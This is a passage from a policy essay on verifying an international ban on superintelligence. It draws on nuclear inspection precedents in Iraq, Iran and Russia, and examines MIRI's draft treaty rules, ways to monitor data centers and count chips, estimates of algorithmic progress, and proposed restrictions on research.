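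In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They did not go ahead at the bombed sites. In October Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

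The missing uranium matters more than the missing plant. The IAEA estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The agency treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, and Iran's stock contained about 265 kilograms, more than ten times as much. Inspectors had verified nearly all of the stock, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. They aim to check such material every month because a government could quickly turn it into a weapon. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored part of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

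### Did inspections help the bombers?

Iran's stated fear resembles Saddam's. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that in November 2026 Iran told other governments that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found. Iran said nothing guaranteed that this information "would not be used for further attacks". Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

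No public evidence shows that IAEA inspectors supplied the targets in 2025, as UNSCOM's eavesdropping reportedly did in 1998. Others first exposed the two best-known enrichment sites. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders announced Fordow in 2009. Still, every government on the Board had learned from years of inspections what each plant contained, which must have been useful to anyone deciding which ones to bomb. The Board's finding of June 12 also gave Israel a public justification, though Israel must have planned a campaign of that size well before then.

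Iran has a motive to exaggerate the danger, because it could use the same argument to hide a weapons project indefinitely. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call its conduct "stonewalling" and say that inspectors could return to the sites safely. Iran's fear would still be reasonable if it were hiding nothing. The IAEA has said that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, but it could not prevent any.

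The attacks also left the attackers knowing less about Iran's uranium. Before June 2025, the IAEA could say where the enriched uranium was and how much there was. The strikes wrecked the plants that had made it and set Iran's program back, but afterwards nobody outside Iran could account for the uranium. Advocates of an AI ban who cite these strikes as a precedent for enforcement should also consider this loss of information.

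### Russia and the end of New START

In August 2022, Russia refused to let American inspectors return under New START, and no government was going to use military force in response. The pandemic had halted the inspections, and Washington wanted to restart them. Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt, complaining that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, so the arrangement was no longer equal. American officials denied this and, in January 2023, declared Russia in breach.

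President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START a month later. Ukrainian drones had recently struck a base for Russian long-range bombers. Putin accused the West of helping with such attacks and said it made no sense to let Americans inspect the same facilities. Like Iraq and Iran, Russia claimed that inspections would help an enemy choose targets. Putin offered no evidence that New START inspectors had helped anyone do this, and no inspectors had visited for almost three years.

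New START did not provide for suspension. Putin could have withdrawn legally by giving three months' notice. Instead, he unlawfully suspended Russia's participation, which was quicker, and promised to stay within the treaty's limits on weapons. The twelve months' notice in MIRI's draft treaty would give other countries time to respond only if the departing government kept admitting inspectors until the year was over.

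The United States retaliated in kind during 2023 by withholding its data and most of its notifications from Russia and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor.

Each country could still learn a good deal about the other's forces by itself. Satellites can photograph missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, so neither side could quickly build a much larger force of launchers in secret. Satellite photographs do not show how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors used to count. Russia could have added hundreds of warheads by putting one more on every missile with room for it, and the silos would have looked the same from above. American officials said they could no longer verify Russia's warhead count, though they did not accuse it of a large build-up.

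Both governments could tolerate that doubt, as they had already tolerated the uncounted warheads in storage. Russia's case supports the suspicion about exits most clearly of the three. Inspections never threatened Russia's sovereignty, and it ended them as soon as it no longer wanted them, losing little beyond its own right to inspect American bases.

### How much warning a refusal gives

A critic can point out that inspectors have never been able to stay in a country whose government was determined to keep them out, and conclude that a system that depends on consent is too weak to prevent a forbidden training run. If one such run could produce a superintelligence that nobody can control, the first breach might be fatal.

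Defenders of inspection reply that a refusal is itself a warning. Even if inspectors have not caught a violation, a government that expels them gives other states reason to suspect one, and those states can respond with sanctions, sabotage or force.

Refusing inspectors is a real warning sign, but it is hard to interpret. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programs, partly because Saddam Hussein feared for his life. Russia turned inspectors away without any known large violation. A rule that treated every refusal as proof of cheating would have been wrong about Iraq's weapons, and that mistake helped lead to the 2003 invasion. Some violators also give no warning, since a state can welcome inspectors at its declared sites while cheating elsewhere.

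Even a correct warning helps only if other states can agree on a response and carry it out before the violator finishes building what is forbidden. In the Iraqi parking lot standoff, the response took four days. In 1998, more than four months passed between Iraq's ban on inspections and the air strikes. North Korea took less than four years to test a nuclear bomb after expelling IAEA inspectors, from December 2002 to October 2006. Its neighbors and the United States negotiated during that time but did not stop it.

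North Korea is the strongest example for critics of an AI ban. It refused inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT, but even this clear warning did not prevent the bomb. Defenders of the ban can answer that a North Korean bomb was terrible but survivable, so other governments had good reason to prefer it to a war. Governments might act faster if they believed that a forbidden AI project would kill everyone. That is plausible, but the ban would then depend on a belief about AI that governments do not yet share.

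### Consent against enforcement

Governments could shorten *R* by agreeing in advance on how to respond to a refusal. But the more certain and severe the response, the harder it is for a government to use its right to leave the treaty. A government that expects to be bombed the day it expels inspectors is in much the same position as Iraq in 1991, even if it signed the treaty freely. Advocates of a ban who promise enforcement that voluntary treaties lacked therefore cannot fully rely on the record of those treaties.

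Nuclear suppliers have found a partial way around this. American agreements on nuclear trade generally let the United States demand its equipment and material back if the buyer tests a bomb or breaks its safeguards agreement. A treaty on AI could similarly let a state leave but require it to give up its imported AI chips first. The state could still reject foreign inspectors, but it would have fewer chips to misuse in their absence. If it refused to hand the chips over, the other states would again have to choose between tolerating the breach and using force.

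The response to a refusal has also depended heavily on who refused. The United States and its allies bombed and eventually invaded Iraq. Iran was bombed while it was still admitting inspectors to its declared sites. Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, lost some visas and access to some data. This pattern should trouble both supporters and critics of an AI ban. Other countries might be able to force a small state to comply, which is the domination that critics fear, but they could not safely force the United States or China, which lead in AI and have nuclear weapons. A ban would last in those two countries only as long as each government wanted to keep it and believed that the other did too.

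## How inspectors could check a data center

The United States and China could trust each other to keep a ban on superintelligence only if their inspectors had something to check. The inspectors would have one advantage over the IAEA in Iraq. The largest AI sites are few and cannot move, and one with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. The chips sit in racks where an inspector can count them.

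### Finding the sites

In November 2025, MIRI's technical staff published the full text of their draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or other chips with the same combined speed. A site that size usually has its own electrical substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Burying the power lines would not do much to hide it, because the digging would be visible to satellites. A violator might hide the computers inside an aluminum smelter, which needs a similar power supply, so Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check inside smelters too.

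*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways to hide a data center, such as building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or placing it inside a power station. A government could also split one training run among many smaller sites. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes relying more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. Very few factories make AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and then make sure it stayed where its owner said it was. Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone by 2025.

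### The rules in MIRI's draft

The draft limits the size of training runs and restricts where owners may keep their chips.

| Subject | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model | None above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | None above 10^23 FLOP |
| Training runs above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | The government reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
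| Training runs below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s | Must be in declared, monitored facilities within 120 days |
| Register of those clusters | Due within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval |
| Challenge inspections | Access within 24 hours, and no more than 20 a year in any one country |

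Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. They would take about a week of continuous use to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times as much. Scher and colleagues set it that low partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

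At the same speed per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, and could do so eight times in the 24 hours a government has to admit challenge inspectors. The draft therefore depends mainly on continuous monitoring inside declared sites, which may include resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and controls built into the chips. If the inspectorate cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors then only have to confirm that it stays off.

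The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, but clusters of 16 to 100 H100s only by the second year.

The draft's challenge inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the draft, it needs the consensus of a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block a challenge inspection on its own territory, while other countries, such as Brazil or France, could not. Both powers would still have to accept continuous monitoring at their declared sites, but challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites. Of the draft's clauses, this is the one that raises the most concern that strong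 states could dominate weak ones.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their plan, including the centralized chips and the tracking of researchers. They propose safeguards such as narrow powers and control shared among several countries. They mainly argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might leave one to ten people with unrivaled power. That comparison depends on somebody keeping control, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely with current methods. It also leaves out lighter regulation, which many critics of a ban would prefer to both a ban and the present course.

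### Which checks could start now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper by researchers from the American research institute RAND and two other organizations, divides the inspectors' task into four parts. They must establish that an owner used the chips as declared, that the declared use was legal, that the known data centers did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centers. Anyone trying to cheat would exploit whichever part was weakest.

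The RAND group proposes six largely independent ways to do all this. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could begin with these because they need little new technology. Training a leading model takes hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI, for example, credited 287 contributors for GPT-4. But a government planning to cheat would pick a small, loyal team, and AI may replace some of the engineers who could have reported the cheating.

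The other methods depend on equipment. The table combines the RAND group's assessments with those of Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness in 2024 and 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | The declared chips exist and stay in place | Could start at once if governments admitted inspectors |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups cannot efficiently share one large training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
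| Power meters and similar sensors | The declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did | Unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | The data passing between chips fit the declared work | New devices; the strongest version needs redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Security features in existing chips | A signed record of the code and data the chips used | Available on some chips, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
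| Better security features in new chips | The same record, with less risk of forgery | Years of development, then possibly millions of replacement chips |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute. They thought five years of serious effort, perhaps less, would probably be enough to make this possible. They were most hopeful about devices attached outside the chips, which engineers might design and install in as little as several months of focused work. The RAND group expected more difficulty, because precise measurements might need a sensor for every chip, and analysts forecast that Nvidia would ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024.

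Scher and colleagues nevertheless think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. The two views are compatible because MIRI's draft relies on physical access where the technology is missing. Inspectors who cannot trust a remote signal can stay in the building or have the chips switched off.

This means that the sooner a ban began, the more its inspections would have to intrude on national sovereignty. Nuclear inspections developed in the opposite order, with weaker systems preparing the way for stronger ones. The draft also describes a gradual route, beginning with voluntary disclosures and joint trials. That would be easier for governments to accept, but AI development would continue in the meantime.

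### How many chips to check

Suppose the owner of a data center declares 10,000 chips, and inspectors suspect the owner has altered some of them, perhaps by disabling a feature that records their work. Examining every chip would take too long, so the inspectors examine a random sample.

If they examine *n* chips out of *N*, each altered chip has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The chance that all *d* altered chips escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. To be 95 percent sure of finding at least one, the inspectors need that chance to be no more than 0.05, which gives

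*n* ≈ *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*d*)).

The last column below uses the draft's assumptions about speed to show how long the altered chips would need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| Altered chips among 10,000 | Chips to examine | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 30 | 12 days |
| 100 | 295 | 117 days |
| 10 | 2,590 | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 9,500 | 32 years |

Finding ten altered chips takes almost nine times as much work as finding 100, but ten chips can do little harm on their own. Inspectors could therefore reasonably aim to catch 100. They could also spread the work over three monthly visits, examining a fresh sample of 100 chips each time, and have the same 95 percent chance of catching the 100 altered chips before they reached the limit.

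Inspectors would have to examine more chips at a larger site, about 2,950 if the same 100 altered chips were among 100,000. Moving chips into fewer buildings, as the draft requires, makes the buildings easier to watch but makes a small number of altered chips harder to find.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered chip when they examine one. If they recognized only half of them, they would have to examine twice as many chips, or 590 in the main example. Inspectors would also have to stop the owner from swapping chips after they announced which ones they wanted to see.

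### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect count of the chips would not reveal a forbidden training run, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. A nuclear inspector who finds undeclared enriched uranium has found what the treaty restricts, but chips are more like centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Computation also leaves no trace like the uranium dust at Turquzabad, and an owner can delete the records and carry the finished model away on ordinary storage drives. Wasil and colleagues therefore think visits to data centers would probably detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

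In one approach, which resembles an audit, the owner declares every job the chips did. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of those jobs on computers they trust and check that the results roughly match. They then estimate from power use how much work the chips did in total. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that total, too little is left over for a secret training run.

How much computation an audit can safely miss depends on the limit. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1 percent error equals the full-time work of 1,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. The RAND group designed its methods to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months, which is at least ten times as much computation as MIRI's draft allows. An audit accurate enough to catch those violations could miss many smaller ones.

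Slowing the connections between groups of chips could help limit large training runs without anyone reading the owner's code. During such a run, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, whereas a finished model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data center. The group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in one training run. At the draft's assumed speed, though, 128 H100s working alone would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so inspectors would still have to check each group.

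These methods are mostly for detecting new training and would not show whether an owner was using a permitted model to help design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would also have to control how models are used, with more invasive measures. AI systems have become much better at research since then, so the 2025 judgment is no longer safe to rely on. Controlling use would require someone to examine what staff and customers were asking the models to do, which raises privacy problems that counting chips does not.

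### One building, many secrets

A single data center may serve private customers, an AI laboratory and the armed forces. To check a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how its owner has connected them and how busy they are. Daley points out that the answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A rival country could use that information in a crisis, and a competing company would pay well for some of it.

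Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare applies directly to data centers. A deal is possible only if the least access that would deter cheating is no more than the most the host could safely allow. By their account, a host should be able to safely allow fairly extensive access to a commercial data center in an open society, but little to a military site in a secretive one. Putting military and commercial work in one building lowers the safe limit for the whole building toward that of a military site.

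Daley places large AI clusters between two older cases, missile silos and fermenters, that Vaynman studied with the political scientist Tristan Volpe. A cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, which stays put and is easy to recognize, but it has as many uses as a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The plant around a fermenter may also be full of unrelated trade secrets.

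Daley argues that better monitoring technology can hinder inspections, even though it could let inspectors learn more from less access. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also find secrets in data that look harmless. A series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. The host must also worry about what future AI systems could extract from the records inspectors keep, so it hands over less. The other side then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the host worry more about spying.

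Domestic politics can make this worse. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity produces a weaker tremor. They were right, but nobody knew how practical such a test would be, and the opponents emphasized the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to similarly treat every imaginable evasion as proof that inspectors need more access.

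In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both *m* and *M*. Daley describes what happens if *M* falls faster, which is possible but not inevitable. Satellites photographed much besides missiles, yet they made it easier for Washington and Moscow to agree on limits. Daley doesn't measure how fast *m* or *M* falls, so the argument is a warning to designers rather than a forecast. It also concerns an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. A ban would require more and give each side more reason to cheat, so the problem would probably be worse.

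### Showing compliance without showing everything else

Countries have traditionally protected secrets during inspections through managed access, such as the covers over New START warheads. At a data center, the simplest step is to keep military computing somewhere else. Harack and colleagues urge governments to stop placing AI facilities beside sensitive equipment now, so that a future inspection would expose less. Governments could do this without a treaty.

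MIRI's draft would also allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. That would make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but anyone running a secret project would naturally want to hide it at such a site. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. The American exemption from the Additional Protocol for national security sites has already drawn that complaint.

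Harack and colleagues describe a more ambitious method. Equipment at the owner's data center would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the programs and data the chips used as they ran. The code does not reveal the data, but it lets others check later that the owner has not changed them. The owner would then send the encrypted data to a neutral data center that both governments had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the code and run the agreed tests, and only the results would leave the building.

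Neither side would have to trust the other's guards. In the RAND group's version, the inspecting side would supply and protect the computers, while the inspected side would control the surrounding rooms, search people for storage devices as they leave, and block radio signals.

A yes-or-no answer contains very little information, so even a thousand such answers could not reveal a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But a single answer could reveal that a site works for the navy, so the two governments would have to agree on both the questions and the size of the answers.

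Inspections need what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that the host can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks. Daley considers it conjecture that the same methods could work for a large data center against a hostile state, and no safeguard can stop that state from combining the inspection results with what its spies already know. In 2025 the neutral data center was still a proposal.

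MIRI's draft, by contrast, requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Each could then check the inspectorate's conclusions for itself, and probably neither would join otherwise. But both would also get every other member's inspection records, and after what the United States did with UNSCOM, those members would have good reason to object.

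### Inspections that nobody has to request

Negotiators of a worldwide ban would also have to settle who starts an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. Treaties with many members used international inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They counted ten clauses that protect satellites and other national technical means from interference, all in two-party treaties, although Scher and colleagues point to similar language in a worldwide treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. These figures show which arrangements negotiators chose, but not which ones caught cheating.

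The Uppsala team designed an AI inspectorate with three layers. The first would monitor continuously, using power-grid data, records of chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and information that companies volunteered. In the second, inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites if the monitoring showed something odd or a member asked. The third would adapt the challenge inspection, in which one government accuses another, so that inspectors would go automatically if computing activity departed far enough from what a country had declared. The team prefers an automatic trigger because, it argues, governments do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia.

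An automatic trigger for inspections would take more sovereignty from states than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Under the Convention, another government must first decide that an accusation is worth the trouble. With a trigger, a state would consent once, when it signed the agreement, and no government would decide on individual inspections. Weak states might gain from this if the trigger applied equally to the United States and China, because strong states could no longer choose whom to accuse.

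The people who set the trigger would gain much of the power. The Uppsala team expects inspection rules to need continuous revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the trigger would need revising too. Experts who could do this are hard to hire because international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectorate might have to borrow staff, as UNSCOM did.

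Monitoring would regularly produce false alarms. If the inspectorate assessed 1,000 innocent sites daily and one assessment in 10,000 set off the alarm by mistake, inspectors would make about 36 needless visits a year. Even at one in 30,000, roughly the error rate of New START's neutron test, they would make about a dozen. Each visit would expose some of the host's secrets, and a government tired of the visits would have a respectable reason to withdraw. A less sensitive trigger would lead to fewer needless visits but miss smaller violations.

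Governments could make inspection the last step in responding to a suspected violation. The RAND group suggests answering ambiguous signs first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation, and only later with more intrusive measures. This would suit violations that develop over months. But MIRI's draft gives a government five days to clarify a concern, and in that time a site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft's computing limit more than 40 times over. Inspectors would probably need the power to pause a suspect cluster while they waited for an answer.

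## Whether monitoring would have to spread beyond data centers

Inspectors can pause a suspect cluster only if they know where it is. They could probably find a site with 10,000 AI chips, but Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight chips in an office. Matthew Barnett expects a ban to require searches for ever smaller computers as training gets cheaper, and critics and advocates disagree most on this point. Inspecting a few industrial sites resembles what arms inspectors have done for decades, but watching small computers, researchers and ideas does not.

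### How fast the hardware requirement shrinks

Training a model to a given level of ability takes less hardware each year because chips improve and developers find better algorithms and data. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed to about a third. By these estimates, the cost each year is about a quarter of what it was the year before.

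Newer estimates of the software part alone are mostly higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of several levels of ability, drew a line through those that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Scher expected a fall of roughly 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked at models trained with similar amounts of computation and found that they improved by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its scale.

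The fastest of these rates probably overstate the pace under a ban. They describe how quickly developers match an ability that somebody has already reached, sometimes by training a small model on the output of a large one. If a ban kept everyone from building the first dangerous system, there would be no such output to train on.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on ever larger training runs, because some improvements save more computation at larger scales. In one experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Epoch AI describes, the modern transformer design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times bigger. The paper's results imply an efficiency gain of only 2.23-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that past gains would have been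 much smaller if training runs had not grown. A ban that froze their size would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers had to extrapolate to runs 100,000 times larger.

Other evidence suggests that limits on hardware would not be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading models. (Peter Barnett of MIRI is not the Matthew Barnett who warned of a police state.) Researchers could have developed half of them on eight or fewer H100s, a cluster too small for inspectors to find, though they might have needed a bigger one to learn which ideas worked at full scale.

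### A worked illustration

Suppose a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips today. Nobody knows the true number, so this is an assumption. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until one chip is enough is

*t* = ln(10,000) / ln(*r*) years.

If the number of chips needed falls fourfold a year, 2,500 are enough after one year, about 156 after three, about ten after five and a single chip after 6.6. If restrictions slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, reaching one chip would take almost 23 years. Both rates are also assumptions. The faster is close to Scher and Thiergart's combined figure, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar guess for algorithms alone from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The slower is a guess at what a fairly successful ban on research might achieve.

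The table also shows when 16 chips would be enough, because MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Where the rate comes from | Years until 16 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Assumed, with research restrictions | 15.9 | 22.7 |
| 2.23-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 8.0 | 11.5 |
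| 4-fold | Assumed, without research restrictions | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast for one year | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The rate of decline matters more than the starting number of chips. At the fourfold rate, starting from 100,000 chips would add less than two years. The illustration's least realistic assumption is that the decline never stops. Researchers must eventually run out of ways to reduce the number of chips needed, but nobody knows whether that will happen before the number falls to one.

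### Models that already exist

Limits on training do not address dangerous models that have already been trained. Peter Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights (the numbers that make up a model) of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, so although an inspector can watch a host government cut up a centrifuge, they have no way to confirm that a deleted file was the last copy.

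Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about five- to tenfold a year.

If a dangerous model escaped, governments would have to control what even small clusters were running. Scher describes software that would scan users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden research. This would involve checking private communications, which American and Soviet missile inspectors never had to read. AI companies already scan for some kinds of misuse, but inspectors would need to know that the scanning covered nearly every computer able to run the model.

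Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model. He counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help develop a more dangerous one, even if it is harmless by itself. AI companies are openly trying to automate their own research, and if one succeeds before a ban begins, inspecting data centers alone will no longer be enough.

### What MIRI would restrict

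MIRI proposes restricting the research that shrinks the compute requirement. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring ordinary consumer computers would be "certainly not morally desirable", and they would rather monitor a limited number of researchers. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares also favor a research ban, though they say it brings them no joy. They would let an individual own perhaps eight unmonitored H100s.

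The draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across many scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Officials would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Member states could not fund, teach or publish banned research, and would have to stop people on their territory from doing it.

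Every government would also need an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighboring fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and officials from the researchers' home country could attend to prevent misconduct. The inspectorate could also track where researchers worked. The United States and China would place auditors inside selected organizations, such as former AI laboratories. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls instead for auditors from an international agency, and for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs.

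How intrusive this would be depends on how many people it covered. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Tracking 5,000 people is like vetting the workforce of one sensitive industry, but a system that tried to cover everyone able to contribute a useful idea would be much more like the one Matthew Barnett fears.

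Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance and leaves open whether governments should use all of them. The mildest include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. Others include sting operations, lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' work computers, and secure workplaces that ban personal phones. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective against secret projects, and automated code review to work best inside known organizations. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

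### Weapons scientists and secret research

The auditors have a good domestic precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, according to Scher, has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors are American officials. A Chinese auditor inside an American AI company would be more like the Soviet monitors in Utah, but would study research rather than measure trucks.

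The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994, paid many former Soviet weapons researchers to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, but the scientists took part voluntarily, so it is a better precedent for offering researchers money.

Inspectors sometimes question scientists. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview staff at the sites they visit. The broadest powers came in 2002, when the Security Council's Resolution 1441 let inspectors interview Iraqis in private and help them and their families leave the country to be interviewed. The Council imposed those terms on a government that was facing invasion. No inspection treaty has provided for tracking researchers in a mostly civilian field from one job to the next.

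The closest case to small-scale AI research may be biological weapons, which a team can develop in an ordinary-looking laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program for years after joining. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose company and defense secrets without catching violators. Governments faced something like the choice that Matthew Barnett describes, and they left the treaty weak instead of building a police state. This gives some reassurance that a ban on superintelligence would not lead to tyranny, but it also suggests that governments might leave the ban too weak to work.

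### Free speech

MIRI's precedents for a research ban are mostly American secrecy laws. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for several months, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

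AI methods would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs because thousands of people already know and teach them. American law has also protected software to some degree. The government restricted the export of encryption as a military technology until 1996, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code. That protection has limits, and a court might accept a narrow ban on work it believed could kill everyone. But the draft would apply to a professor explaining a training method to students, and the officials running the system could change which methods it covered.

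Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary. They therefore disagree with Matthew Barnett more about how many people a lasting ban would have to affect than about what it would require. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments do not commonly monitor research on algorithms, largely because of political and practical difficulties, so there is little experience to show who is right.

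### Acting early

Peter Barnett argues that governments can keep the eventual monitoring system smaller by preparing now. He wants them to track AI chips, keep chip-making equipment in few countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips. These steps would not stop AI development, but they would leave fewer hidden chips to search for if governments later decided to stop it.

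This is sensible, but it does not remove the problem of research, because he also thinks holding AI back for more than a few months would require some research restrictions. His argument for haste is also hard to test. He says nobody can recognize the point of no return in advance, which is a reason to act early whatever the date.

### Krueger's plan and Mattila's objections

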